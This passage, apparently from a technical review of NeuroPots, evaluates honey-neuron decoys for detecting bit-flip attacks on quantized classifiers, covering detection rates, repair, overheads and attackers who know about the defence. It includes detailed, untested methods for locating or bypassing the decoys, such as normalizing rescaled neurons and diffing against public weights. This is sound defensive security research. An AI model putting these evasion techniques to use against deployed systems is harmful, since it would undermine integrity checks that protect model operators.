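| 0.5% (random canaries) | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| 30% (weak lure) | 30% | 66% | 83% | 99% |
| 70% (honey weights) | 70% | 97.3% | 99.8% | over 99.99% |

Detection can therefore be nearly certain even when the decoys miss 30% of flips, as long as the attack needs several flips. An attack that needs only one or two has a real chance of going undetected.

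Assuming that flips are independent probably overstates the detection rate. All the flips in one attack come from the same batch of images, and the search chooses each one on a network that the earlier flips have already damaged. If the batch leaves the honey neurons weakly active, the decoys may repeatedly fail to attract flips. Suppose that in half of all attacks every flip lands in a honey weight, and in the other half each flip does so with probability 0.4. The average probability is still 0.7, but five-flip attacks would escape detection 3.9% of the time instead of 0.2%.

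Another experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that real flips do cluster. As a baseline, they monitored randomly chosen neurons in ResNet-20, presumably without any honey neurons, and had to watch at least half the neurons to detect more than 90% of attacks. Breaking an ordinary ResNet-20 took 13 to 16 flips on average. If those flips were independent, watching about 15% of the neurons would have been enough. An attack with only three or four independent flips would require watching about half, so the most likely explanation is that an attack hits the same few neurons several times.

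Clustered bit flips are harder to catch by watching neurons at random, because each extra flip in the same neuron adds no new chance of detection, but they are easier to catch if the defender can decide where they cluster. Liu and colleagues detected every attack with honey neurons making up 2.8% of the same network.

### Results against unaware attackers

The main experiments covered six networks and three data sets. VGG-16 and ResNet-20 classified CIFAR-10 images, while AlexNet, ResNet-34 and MobileNet-V2 classified ImageNet images. WideResNet-28 sorted one-second recordings of spoken commands from Google's Speech Commands collection into 12 classes. The honey neurons came from the one-shot method.

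Liu and colleagues attacked each network with unrestricted progressive bit search (BFA), a targeted attack (T-BFA) that made the network misclassify inputs from one randomly chosen class as another, and DeepHammer. They ran each attack 50 times on each network, with a different random seed each time, and simulated the bit flips in software. The attacker had no knowledge of the defence.

The defence flagged all 900 attacked models, including those hit by targeted attacks, which can leave accuracy mostly intact. It caught these because the checksum depends only on the stored weights, not on the network's outputs. Repair was less reliable. The table gives the mitigation success rate, which is the share of attacked models whose accuracy returned to within three points of the original.

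| Network | Average flips in a DeepHammer attack | Repaired after BFA | Repaired after targeted attack | Repaired after DeepHammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 22 | 98% | 98% | 92% |
| ResNet-20 | 5 | 96% | 94% | 90% |
| AlexNet | 13 | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| ResNet-34 | 8 | 90% | 92% | 86% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 3 | 84% | 80% | 78% |
| WideResNet-28 | 3 | 86% | 86% | 82% |
| Average | | 90.33% | 90% | 85.33% |

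DeepHammer leaves more damage behind. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its limit of one flip per page, which scatters the flips so that fewer land in honey weights. Larger pages make this limit stricter, but they changed the results little. As the page size rose from 4 to 64 kilobytes, the trapping rate fell from 72.3% to 68.9%, while detection stayed at 100% and the mitigation success rate at 92% or above. A larger page also contains more honey weights, which gives the single permitted flip more chances to hit one.

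The three-point allowance is measured against the network without honey neurons, so planting them uses up part of it before any attack begins. Planting them made MobileNet-V2 1.9 points worse, so a repaired model could be only about 1.1 points worse than it was just before the attack and still count as a success. That may be one reason why MobileNet-V2 has the lowest figures in the table.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of repair after a targeted attack. Each ImageNet class contains a thousandth of the images, so misclassifying a whole class lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 points. A network could be within three points of its original accuracy and still classify every image of a hen as a goose. Liu and colleagues give no separate figure for the class under attack, so the 90% average for targeted attacks is weak evidence of how often the repair prevented the misclassification the attacker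 wanted.

MobileNet-V2 also has the detection result that is hardest to explain. It had only 20 honey maps, whose weights had been made only 10% more sensitive, and attacks needed about three flips with or without the honey maps. To catch 98% of three-flip attacks, each flip would have to land in a honey weight about 73% of the time, assuming the flips are independent. A 10% boost to a few randomly chosen maps doesn't seem nearly enough for that. Perhaps one of the chosen maps was already a weak point that nearly every attack hit. Liu and colleagues don't report a trapping rate for this network, which would help explain the result.

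### Repair when some flips remain

The clean copy restores only the honey weights, so any flips elsewhere stay in the model, but accuracy often recovers almost completely. Liu and colleagues show this with three BFA attacks on a VGG-16 whose honey neurons they had created by retraining. Its accuracy before the attacks was 91.3%.

In the first attack, 10 of the 13 flips landed in honey weights. Accuracy fell to 10.65%, about the level of guessing, and rose to 90.31% after the repair, with three flips still in place. In the second, all six flips landed in honey weights, and the repair restored accuracy to exactly 91.3%. In the third, six of the ten flips landed in honey weights, but accuracy returned to 91.34%, slightly above its starting level.

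This is largely because the search picks each later flip for the damage it adds on top of the earlier ones. In all three attacks, the first three flips landed in honey weights. Once the defender undoes those, the remaining flips are in a network they were not chosen for and lose most of their effect.

Liu and colleagues go further and say that their defence always traps the most destructive flips. Their own results don't support "always". DeepHammer left 44 of 300 models more than three points below their original accuracy after repair, and in those cases some of the flips outside the honey weights must have done serious harm without the rest. (Accuracy lost in planting the honey neurons may have tipped a few of them over the line.)

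These models did raise an alarm, so the defender could still reload the whole network from a trusted file. But the defender can't tell from the honey weights alone when that is necessary, because after any repair every honey filter matches its reference again, whether or not the rest of the network is intact. Kummer and colleagues criticize NeuroPots because it can't certify that a network is back in its original state, so someone has to test the repaired model. A cautious defender would use the repair to keep the service running and replace the model soon afterwards. Li and colleagues want such a stopgap because halting the system to download clean weights can cause a long delay.

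*BitFlipScope* (2025), a paper on locating and repairing flipped bits in language models, reports that NeuroPots can restore "the model's accuracy" to 90%. This appears to be a misreading of the average mitigation success rate, which is a share of attacks. AlexNet, for example, was only 57.47% accurate before any attack, so restoring its accuracy would not bring it to 90%.

### What makes the decoys work better

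Liu and colleagues used ResNet-20 to test how honeypot design affects the trapping rate. They raised γ, which usually helped, and varied the number of honey neurons per layer and the number of layers containing them.

Increasing the number of honey neurons in each chosen layer from one to five raised the trapping rate for every attack tested. This is the most dependable way to strengthen the defence, but every added neuron brings more weights to check and copy.

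In one test, a fixed total of 20 honey maps was spread over 2 to 14 layers. Using more layers trapped more flips for most attacks. This makes sense because the search compares the best candidates from every layer, and a layer without honey neurons has only ordinary weights as candidates.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spreading honey neurons across more layers. When Liu and colleagues used four layers, for example, they used the first four, so each increase in the number of layers also moved some of the honey neurons deeper. Depth itself may matter, since errors in early layers tend to grow as they pass through later ones.

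Spreading honey maps across too many layers can also weaken protection. With more than about ten layers, some layers had only one honey map, and an attacker could avoid it by skipping the most active neurons, leaving that layer unprotected. The main experiments therefore used at least two per layer.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues also monitored naturally active neurons, again two in each of ten layers. These trapped far fewer flips than the honey neurons did, especially when the attacker avoided the bits with the largest gradients.

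### How much the 100% can support

A defence that detects 50 attacks out of 50 may still miss some attacks. If it missed 6% of them, it would still catch 50 in a row about one time in twenty. By the rule of three, a common shortcut, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials with no failures is about 3/n, which is also 6% for n = 50. Medical researchers face the same problem in small trials of new treatments where no patient has a side effect, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other confidence levels.

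Pooling all 900 attacks would lower the limit to about 0.3%, but only if the miss rate were the same in every case, which is unlikely when one network takes 22 flips to break and another takes three. The short attacks are the main concern, and the more cautious figure is a better guide for those.

The 50 runs also seem to have used the same honey neurons throughout, while each seed gave the attacker a different batch of images. The defender picks those neurons at random, so some picks will be better than others. Preparing the same network many times with different honey neurons, and attacking every version, would give a fairer estimate of what a new user could expect.

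All six networks are image or speech classifiers with 8-bit weights, and Liu and colleagues chose the settings for each. The results are strong evidence that honey weights attract progressive bit search in networks like these. They don't establish a detection rate for other kinds of model, and *BitFlipScope* notes that most methods for detecting and repairing bit flips come from work on networks smaller than today's language models.

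Independent tests are scarce. Kummer and colleagues adapted NeuroPots to graph neural networks and detected at least 99% of attacks, but a much smaller share of individual flips. This agrees with the arithmetic above, since one trapped flip is enough to raise the alarm.

Pranto and colleagues used NeuroPots on three image classifiers and counted the flips an attacker needed to reduce accuracy by more than 10%, averaged over five runs. Besides the ResNet-50 result already mentioned, an ordinarily trained LeNet with 25 honey neurons took 11 flips, and a ResNet-18 with 50 honey neurons took 15 flips. They didn't report a detection rate, so we can't use their experiment to check the 100% figure.

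Their ResNet-50 result is also hard to reconcile with the original work, in which Liu and colleagues found that networks with honey neurons usually break after fewer flips. Pranto and colleagues reduced an ordinary ResNet-50 to random guessing with 11 flips, but needed 17 to cause a much smaller loss of accuracy in one with honey neurons. Both results could be right if Pranto and colleagues let the defence repair the honey weights during the attack, but they don't say whether they did. No one seems to have repeated the original detection experiment on the same image classifiers.

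## What do sentinel weights cost in accuracy, memory, time and fragility?

Honey neurons make a network slightly less accurate, larger and slower, even if nobody attacks it. They also make it easier to break, which is a serious problem only if the alarm fails.

### Accuracy

Liu and colleagues measured the accuracy of all six networks before and after planting. The table gives percentages, with the points lost in brackets.

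| Network | No honey neurons | After retraining | After one-shot method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 90.34 | 89.34 (1.00) | 90.24 (0.10) |
| VGG-16 | 92.07 | 91.30 (0.77) | 91.82 (0.25) |
| AlexNet | 57.47 | 56.16 (1.31) | 56.04 (1.43) |
| ResNet-34 | 72.56 | 71.21 (1.35) | 71.05 (1.51) |
| MobileNet-V2 | 71.89 | 70.16 (1.73) | 69.96 (1.93) |
| WideResNet-28 | 97.73 | 96.58 (1.15) | 97.12 (0.61) |

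Retraining lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on average and the one-shot method by 1.0, so a defender without training hardware loses no extra accuracy on average by using the one-shot method. Retraining did slightly better on the three ImageNet networks and worse on the others. Liu and colleagues give no spread for these figures, and the smallest losses mean little, since 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 is only ten of the 10,000 test images.

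In a very accurate network, a drop of less than one percentage point in accuracy can mean a large relative increase in errors. WideResNet-28 misclassified 2.27% of recordings before planting and 2.88% after the one-shot method, about a quarter more. After retraining, it made about 50% more errors than the original network.

Kummer and colleagues scale each honey neuron by its own factor, partly to reduce the rounding error, but the error in their graph networks was comparable to that of NeuroPots. Their method also sets three quarters of the weights to zero, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using separate factors.

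### Why MobileNet-V2 lost the most

MobileNet-V2 had only 20 honey maps and the smallest γ, 1.1, yet it lost the most accuracy. Its compact design, which was already known to be fragile under quantization, is a more likely explanation than size alone, since ResNet-20 is less than a tenth as large and lost much less with either method.

*Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which converting MobileNet-V2 to 8 bits reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 70.9% to 0.1%. The paper traces this drop to the network's depthwise layers, where each output map reads a single input map through one small filter. Some filters have much larger weights than others, so a step size that suits the largest can round the smallest to zero. Each filter also has only nine weights, too few for rounding errors to average out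 reliably. *Fighting Quantization Bias With Bias* (2019) likewise attributes MobileNets' low tolerance for noise to their lack of redundancy.

The same reasoning probably applies to honey neurons. In an ordinary layer, a honey map's rounding error is diluted because the map is one of many inputs to each sum, but in a depthwise layer it is the only input. Suppose a filter's largest code is 4. Dividing by γ = 3 gives 1.33, which rounds to 1, so the connection ends up 25% too weak. With γ = 1.1, the code stays at 4 and the connection ends up 10% too strong.

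This sensitivity to rounding is presumably why Liu and colleagues went as low as 1.1. They don't report MobileNet-V2's accuracy at higher values, and rounding may not fully explain the loss, since retraining reduced accuracy nearly as much as the one-shot method did.

MobileNets also use ReLU6, a version of ReLU that caps activations at 6. *Same, Same But Different* (2019) points out that the cap breaks the exact rescaling property. A defender who multiplied the incoming weights by γ = 3 would turn an activation of 4 into 6 instead of 12, but the outgoing weights would still have been divided by 3. Multiplying by γ after the activation function avoids the problem.

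### Memory and time

Storing a clean copy of the honey weights takes extra memory. Checking the honey weights, and repairing them if necessary, adds time to each inference (one run of the network).

| Network | Honey neurons | Model size | Clean copy | Inference time | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 20 | 0.27 MB | 3.7 KB (1.3%) | 1.13 ms | 0.11 ms (9.7%) |
| VGG-16 | 100 | 34 MB | 120 KB (0.4%) | 4.89 ms | 0.07 ms (1.4%) |
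| AlexNet | 200 | 61 MB | 570 KB (0.9%) | 48.22 ms | 0.87 ms (1.8%) |
| ResNet-34 | 150 | 22 MB | 99 KB (0.5%) | 13.45 ms | 0.69 ms (5.1%) |
| MobileNet-V2 | 20 | 3.5 MB | 3.8 KB (0.1%) | 31.98 ms | 0.34 ms (1.1%) |
| WideResNet-28 | 100 | 36 MB | 330 KB (0.9%) | 12.19 ms | 0.55 ms (4.5%) |

The size of the clean copy depends on the number of honey neurons and the number of weights leading out of each. The ResNet-20 figures are consistent with a simple count that assumes two honey maps in each of the first ten layers. Seven of those layers have 16 kernels and three have 32, and each kernel has nine weights for every honey map. That makes 3,744 honey weights, or 3.7 KB.

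With five honey maps per layer, the same count gives 9,072 weights, because the input image has only three colour channels to enlarge. This is 3.38% of the network's 268,336 weights, the same storage overhead that Liu and colleagues report for that setting. The match suggests that they used the first ten layers of this network instead of drawing layers at random. The copy therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of honey neurons. The 3.38% does not include the reference sums, which at two bytes per filter would add about 22% to the copy unless the defender recomputed them from the clean weights.

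Within one network, the added time also grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons checked. Checking 2.8% of ResNet-20's neurons took 0.11 ms, and checking half of them took 1.82 ms. This proportionality doesn't hold across networks, since VGG-16 has five times as many honey maps as ResNet-20 but takes less time to check. The percentage slowdown depends heavily on how long the network takes to run without the check. An added 0.11 ms slows ResNet-20 by 9.7% but would slow MobileNet-V2 by 0.3%.

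These timings probably leave out the time that secure storage adds. Liu and colleagues ran their simulations on a workstation with an AMD processor, but the protected environments they propose are for Intel and Arm chips.

Pranto and colleagues report much longer times. Their ResNet-50 took 0.84 seconds with 150 honey neurons and a 99 KB clean copy, and 0.37 seconds with 30 honey neurons and a 34 KB copy. If the added time is proportional to the number of honey neurons, the network would take about 0.25 seconds with none, and adding 150 would more than triple that. They don't give a time without honey neurons or explain what the measurement covers, so it isn't clear why their result differs so much from the 5.1% for ResNet-34.

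### A weakness that really exists

A decoy attracts flips only because flips there do real damage, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that planting one helps attackers reach their goal. The table shows the average number of flips in each attack, without and then with honey neurons.

| Network | BFA | Targeted attack | DeepHammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 13 → 4 | 13 → 4 | 16 → 5 |
| VGG-16 | 32 → 10 | 35 → 11 | 41 → 22 |
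| AlexNet | 13 → 10 | 13 → 10 | 16 → 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 9 → 5 | 8 → 6 | 11 → 8 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| WideResNet-28 | 5 → 3 | 5 → 4 | 6 → 3 |

For DeepHammer on ResNet-20, the standard deviation also fell from 6 flips to 1. An attacker whose images happened to be of little help against the ordinary network could still break the protected one quickly.

The drop in required flips matters most when it makes an attack feasible on real hardware. According to Kummer and colleagues, researchers consider more than 25 flips difficult and 50 an upper limit. DeepHammer needs 41 flips on the ordinary VGG-16, which is in the difficult range, but only 22 on the protected one, which is below it. These limits may now be too low because they predate the dense bit flips that researchers produced on GPUs in 2026.

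Liu and colleagues counted these flips without repairing anything during the attack, so the figures describe a protected network with no working detector. That could happen if an attacker altered the reference sums, an operator switched off the check to save time, or someone copied the model to another machine without its detector. In each case, the network would be easier to break than if the defender had done nothing.

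A late check can cause the same problem. DeepHammer made 13 flips in 66 seconds, or about one every five seconds. At that rate, an attacker would need about 80 seconds to break the ordinary ResNet-20 and 25 seconds to break the protected one. A defender who checked once a minute could find the protected network already guessing at random, while the ordinary one would still be partly working. Checking at every inference avoids this on a busy server, because the defender would restore a flipped honey weight within milliseconds, long before the next flip.

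Accidental flips are much less of a concern, because they can land anywhere. Honey weights make up 1.4% of ResNet-20's weights, and with γ = 3 an error in one of them has three times its former effect on the next layer. If the honey neurons originally had typical activations, a random flip would disturb the next layer about 3% more on average (0.986 × 1 + 0.014 × 3 = 1.028), even if it raised no alarm.

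Networks also tolerate random flips well. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) cites earlier work showing that a network degrades significantly only after a very large number of random faults. Liu and Chen flipped about 15.7 million random bits in the language model Qwen2.5-7B in each of 1,000 trials, and its perplexity rose above 100 in only 3.4% of them. But an average can hide rare, severe failures, and a honey channel with a very large activation could cause more of them.

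No one seems to have measured how honey neurons affect accidental failures. Kummer and colleagues found no significant increase in vulnerability to deliberate attacks with their own honeypots, but their p-value was 0.005 and they used a strict cut-off of 0.001.

A defender can recover some of the lost robustness by making the rest of the network less sensitive. A ResNet-50 with 150 honey neurons lost more than 10% of its accuracy after 17 flips, but it took 31 flips when Pranto and colleagues also used their flatter training. For large networks, they limited the extra training time to 18% by applying the method to only some of the layers.

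### Deployment and maintenance

The clean copy is small, but it needs memory that the attacker can't change. Pranto and colleagues observe that operators have not widely adopted defences that require changes to hardware or system software. On a GPU server, the weights are in the GPU's memory, while SGX and TrustZone protect memory on the CPU's side, so the defender would have to move either the weights or the reference values across for each comparison. Liu and colleagues suggest resetting the detection and recovery system if an attacker reaches the protected data.

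False alarms from harmless memory errors should be very rare. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) reports ten double-bit errors and nine contained uncorrectable memory errors on the H100 GPUs of a large computing system since August 2024. The 99 KB of honey weights in ResNet-34 would occupy about one part in 800,000 of an 80 GB card's memory. Even if all 19 errors had struck random locations on cards holding these weights, the chance that any of them hit a honey weight would be about 1 in 40,000. Memory without error correction would produce more errors, but each would be just as unlikely to hit a honey weight.

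The defender's own updates are more likely to cause false alarms. Fine-tuning changes the honey weights, so the old sums no longer match, and an automatic repair would overwrite the new weights with the old ones. The defender therefore has to make a new clean copy and new sums for every release, and replant the honey neurons if the update weakened them. Replanting takes little compute with the one-shot method, while embedding by retraining adds another round of training each time.

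Quantizing the model again can remove the decoys. Nagel and colleagues prepare networks for 8-bit conversion with cross-layer equalization, which uses the same rescaling as the one-shot method but for the opposite purpose. For each channel, they multiply the incoming weights by a factor and divide the outgoing weights by it, so that both sets have the same range. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) describes the procedure for networks such as MobileNet-V2.

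Suppose a channel's incoming weights have a range of 8 and its outgoing weights a range of 2. Equalization gives both a range of √(8 × 2), or 4. If the defender has already built γ = 2 into the weights, the honey neuron's ranges are 16 and 1, but their product is still 16, so equalization again gives 4 and 4, which undoes the planting.

If γ is a separate multiplication after the activation function, equalizing the weights on either side reduces the enlargement from γ to √γ. With γ = 3, the honey neuron's activation would be only about 1.7 times its value without planting. This follows from the equalization formula, but there seems to be no published test of it on honey neurons. The defender can avoid this reduction by planting the honey neurons after equalization.

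## How could an attacker who knows about the sentinels avoid them?

An attacker who suspects that some weights are decoys will try to avoid them, and an attack that hits none raises no alarm. Liu and colleagues found that their defence held up well against attackers who knew how it worked, but they concede that it fails against one who knows where the honey neurons are.

### Three levels of knowledge

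The threat model for honey neurons includes three attackers. All of them have the deployed network's structure, weights and gradients, along with some of the training data, but none can reach the detector or the clean copy. The basic attacker doesn't know about honey neurons and runs an ordinary search. The expert attacker knows that the network contains honey neurons and that the defender checks for flipped bits. This attacker may also know how the defender chooses and enlarges the neurons, but not how many there are or where they are. The oracle attacker knows everything, including the position of every honey neuron.

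The expert can read every weight in the network but doesn't know which are honey weights. The defence therefore depends on honey neurons looking ordinary to someone who can study the whole network.

### Four ways to avoid the decoys

Liu and colleagues devised four strategies for the expert attacker. Each modifies DeepHammer, the attack limited to one flip per memory page, to exclude some weights from its search.

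Honey weights have enlarged gradients, so the simplest way to avoid them is to rank the weights in each layer by gradient, discard the top 2% and search the rest.

The attacker can also rule out whole neurons by measuring how active each neuron or feature map is and excluding every outgoing weight of the most active 5%. This removes all of a suspected neuron's outgoing weights, whereas the gradient rule removes only those that rank high.

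A defender who expects this will hide honey neurons lower in the activation ranking. The attacker may therefore do the reverse and flip only weights that lead out of the most active 5% of neurons, guessing that those are natural.

In the last strategy, the attacker first runs the search 50 times on their own copy of the network, with different images each time. The attacker then treats any neuron whose weights take more than two flips as a possible sentinel and avoids it in the real attack.

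All four strategies still rely on gradients, unlike the attack in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026).

The defence detected every attack by every strategy on all six networks. The table shows the average number of flips the attacker needed to reduce each network's accuracy to chance, and how often the repair brought accuracy back to within three points of its original level.

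| Network | No honey neurons, unaware attacker | Honey neurons, unaware attacker | Skip largest gradients | Skip most active | Attack only most active | Skip often-hit neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 16 | 5 | 17 | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| VGG-16 | 41 | 22 | 75 | 80 | 62 | 60 |
| AlexNet | 16 | 13 | 31 | 29 | 17 | 20 |
| ResNet-34 | 11 | 8 | 16 | 18 | 13 | 12 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
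| WideResNet-28 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| Average mitigation success rate | | 85.33% | 76.33% | 74.67% | 82.33% | 80.67% |

Attackers who knew about the sentinels were no better at avoiding detection, but they did more lasting damage. The repair did worst on ResNet-34 when the attacker skipped the weights with the largest gradients, working only 64% of the time.

Avoiding the honey neurons took up to four times as many flips as targeting them, but no avoidance strategy took more than about twice as many as the ordinary attack on a network without honey neurons. On ResNet-20, the strategies took 17 to 20 flips and the ordinary attack took 16. Skipping the best targets would make an attack longer on any network, and Liu and colleagues ran the four strategies only on networks with honey neurons, so it isn't clear how much of the increase is due to the honey neurons.

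### Why cautious attackers still got caught

These networks had too many honey neurons for such small exclusions to remove them all. ResNet-34 had 15 honey maps in each of its ten chosen layers. Its widest layers have 512 feature maps, so honey weights make up at least 2.9% of any chosen layer. An attacker who discards 2% of the weights will leave some honey weights in the search even if all the honey weights rank at the top.

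The same applies to skipping neurons. Many layers of ResNet-20 have 16 feature maps, and 5% of 16 is less than one. An attacker who rounds up skips one map, so at least one of the layer's two honey maps remains among the maps they might target.

An attacker can skip more, but then needs many more flips. When the attacker discarded the top 10% of weights by gradient, the flips needed rose by a factor of 13.9 on AlexNet, 14.6 on ResNet-34 and more than 12.2 on VGG-16. The exact figure for VGG-16 is unknown because Liu and colleagues stopped each attack at 500 flips, which is 12.2 times the 41 that the ordinary network needs. Skipping the most active 30% of neurons multiplied the flips needed by 10.1 to 13.9. It also lowered the mitigation success rate by about 20%, though the defence still detected every attack.

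The lure probably contributed little to some of those detections. At 14.6 times the usual number, an attack on ResNet-34 takes roughly 150 flips. Honey weights make up about half a percent of that network, so 150 flips placed at random would hit at least one with probability 1 − 0.995¹⁵⁰, or about 53%. An attacker who tries to avoid the decoys by ruling out too many weights needs so many flips that even passive canaries would often detect the attack.

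Whether an attacker can make the extra flips depends on the memory. Pranto and colleagues write that Rowhammer attacks can usually flip fewer than 10 to 20 bits in secure memory modules, and Kummer and colleagues cite an estimate that 25 flips in a row would take hours. By these figures, an attacker could carry out the milder strategies on ResNet-34, WideResNet-28 and MobileNet-V2, but not a 150-flip attack. Both figures predate the dense GPU flips of 2026.

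These results make MobileNet-V2's perfect detection rate even harder to explain. The defence detected every attack that skipped the most active 5% of neurons and every attack confined to that 5%. Unless those rules applied only in some layers, the two attacks had no neurons in common, so a single honey map that happened to be a natural weak point couldn't explain both results, although it could explain why the defence detected the unaware attacks. Attack length can't explain the two results either, because each attack needed only three flips.

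### Why a stronger lure is easier to spot

The defender wants honey neurons that greedy attackers will target and suspicious attackers won't avoid, but both kinds of attacker use the same rankings. Suppose the feature maps in a layer have average activations between 0.5 and 4, and the defender picks one at 1. Scaling it by γ = 5 raises it to 5, above every ordinary map, so an unaware attacker would target it first but one who skips the most active maps would avoid it. Scaling it by γ = 2 raises it only to 2, so the suspicious attacker wouldn't skip it but may target ordinary maps at 3 or 3.5 instead.

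Because the defender doesn't know where in the ranking the attacker will cut, Liu and colleagues spread honey neurons through it and recommend keeping γ "generally less than 3". Many of these neurons will be weak lures, so the defender needs more of them.

### Can an attacker beat the defence with a threshold?

In *Forget and Rewire*, Nazari, Makrani and colleagues (2024) argue that because honey neurons work by being unusually sensitive, an attacker who knows about them can ignore every parameter whose sensitivity exceeds a preset threshold. They developed a competing defence for transformers, which splits an important connection's input between its own weight and copies of that weight placed in connections the network hardly uses. In their conference slides, they shorten the argument to one line, saying that an expert attacker bypasses NeuroPots by setting a threshold.

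They didn't test the claim, since their experiments compare the two defences only on lost accuracy. They also don't discuss a very similar earlier attempt by Liu and colleagues, who applied a threshold by discarding the top 2% or 10% of gradients in each layer and found that it never prevented detection.

The argument would be right if honey weights were clearly separated from ordinary ones, as they might be with a large γ. With a moderate γ, the two groups overlap, so a low threshold removes many useful targets along with the decoys, and a high one leaves some decoys in the search.

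Nazari and colleagues mention that the architecture and weights of many models are public, on sites such as Hugging Face. This seems more dangerous to honey neurons, although they don't make that connection. If a defender downloads such a model and plants honey neurons with the one-shot method, an attacker can download the original too and compare the two versions. Most weights will match, but the honey weights will be smaller by a factor of γ, so the attacker will know every location without running a search.

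Retraining would make the comparison less clear, because it changes many weights a little. But the attacker could still measure that the honey neurons are about γ times as active as in the original. A defender who starts from a public model should therefore probably fine-tune it privately before planting sentinels, so that the attacker has no exact original to compare it with.

An attacker with access to the original network could also tell that a trap exists. Liu and colleagues argue that attackers will find it hard to notice the honey neurons because they don't usually know how many flips it would take to break the clean network. But an attacker with the clean ResNet-20 could find out that it takes about 16, and would have reason to suspect a version that breaks after five.

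### Can an attacker undo the rescaling?

What follows is analysis, since no one seems to have published such an attack.

The attacker may be able to find the honey neurons without the original model. A visible multiplication by γ on a few maps would identify them at once. Even if the defender builds γ into the incoming weights, the rescaling leaves traces there.

An attacker could copy the network and rescale every neuron in the copy to a common standard, such as the same average size of outgoing weights, adjusting the activations so that the copy computes the same function. Like cross-layer equalization, this cancels whatever factor the defender used, apart from rounding. If the attacker runs both the gradient ranking and the trial flips on this copy, using the same size of flip for every neuron in a layer, the honey weights are no longer especially attractive targets. The attacker then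 flips the chosen bits in the real network.

The attack would lose the extra damage from flipping honey weights and should need about as many flips as on an ordinary network, which is 11 for ResNet-34. If each flip had a 0.5% chance of hitting a honey weight, matching their share of all weights, the chance of detection would be 1 − 0.995¹¹, or about 5%. The real figure could be higher, because some of the chosen neurons may have been natural targets before the defender enlarged them.

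Normalization might also reveal the decoys directly. In a layer with 64 kernels, a honey map has 576 outgoing weights, enough for the attacker to measure their typical spread to within about 3%. With γ = 3, that spread is a third of its original value, so a honey map would stand out clearly if all the maps in the layer were otherwise alike. In practice the maps differ, sometimes by large factors, which partly hides the honey maps. With γ = 1.1, the change would be practically invisible. Testing this would be easy and would help show how well honey neurons can hide.

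### Running the attack to find the trap

The fourth strategy, counting hits over many runs, also looks stronger in principle than it was in the tests. Even with 100 runs, the attacker found only a small share of the honey neurons on the three networks where Liu and colleagues measured this.

The counting rule may be the reason. As described, the attacker counts each neuron's flips separately in each run and suspects only neurons with more than two. An attack on MobileNet-V2 takes three flips, so the attacker would suspect a neuron only if all three hit it. An attacker who added up the counts across runs would learn far more. Fifty runs on the protected ResNet-20, at five flips each, give 250 flips. If 70% land in honey weights, the 20 honey maps receive almost nine each on average, while the other 680 or so maps receive about 0.1 each.

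The flips would not spread so evenly, and some honey maps might never be hit. The attacker could exclude the ones already found and repeat the process until no neuron stood out. Fifty batches of 128 images take 6,400 images, and the public CIFAR-10 dataset has 60,000, although Liu and colleagues consider it generous to assume that an attacker has enough data for many runs. The attacker also does the runs on their own copy of the network, so they cannot set off the alarm.

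A similar strategy has already defeated a honeypot for neural networks, the defence against adversarial inputs presented in *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019). This defence trains a trapdoor into the network. Inputs that exploit the trapdoor produce a characteristic pattern of internal activations, called a signature, and the defender rejects any input whose activations resemble it too closely.

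Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, searched for altered images that would fool the classifier without matching the signature. The detection rate fell to 0%, with the detector set to reject 10% of harmless inputs. An attacker who didn't know the signature could estimate it by running ordinary attacks and averaging the activations they produced. If sentinel weights reliably attract attacks, an attacker can find them in a similar way, by running attacks and counting how often each weight is flipped.

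That break also affects how much we can conclude from the NeuroPots tests. Shan and colleagues had tested their own defence against adaptive attackers, and it had held up reasonably well. Carlini then broke it within two and a half hours of first looking at the code. His first successful attack used the same formula as one of theirs, and he couldn't explain why his version worked when theirs had failed. Shan and colleagues later added randomness and more layers to the defence, but Carlini did not test the new version.

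Liu and colleagues likewise designed all the adaptive attacks on their defence. The other groups that have reused NeuroPots (Kummer and colleagues, and Pranto and colleagues) tested it only against attackers who knew nothing about it. Someone who wants a defence to work has less reason to keep improving an attack that fails, so the perfect detection of experts is weaker evidence than the perfect detection of unaware attackers. It does help the defender that an attacker can only flip whole bits, whereas someone altering an image can adjust it in tiny steps until it passes a detector. The attacker here also has no copy of the detector to test against.

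### An attacker who knows every location

Liu and colleagues accept that an oracle attacker can bypass the honey neurons completely by leaving those few neurons out of the search for bits to flip. None of the flips change a monitored weight, so the defender gets no alarm and repairs nothing.

One defense against an attacker who avoids the sentinels is to make the rest of the network harder to break. This defense sorts the layers into three groups by the size of their largest gradients. In the most sensitive layers, every neuron becomes a honey neuron. In the next group, the most active neurons become honey neurons, and up to half of the remaining neurons, again the most active ones, become "enhanced" neurons, which receive a factor below 1. A factor of 0.5 halves a neuron's activation and doubles its outgoing weights, so a flipped bit does about half as much damage. The least sensitive layers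 stay unchanged.

For ResNet-20, they varied the share of honey neurons in the middle group of layers:

| Share of neurons made into honey neurons in the middle layers | Honey weights in the whole network | Flips an oracle attacker needed |
|---|---|---|
| no defence | none | 14 |
| 5% | 1.8% | 82 |
| 10% | 2.0% | 125 |
| 15% | 2.2% | 169 |
| 20% | 2.4% | 243 |

On ResNet-34 the number rose from 10 to 130, on AlexNet from 15 to 181, and on VGG-16 from 41 to more than 500.

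These figures measure the attacker's effort, not the detection rate. An oracle attacker who made all 243 flips would still raise no alarm. The countermeasure turns a tamper signal into a way of hardening the network, and its value depends on how many bits an attacker can flip.

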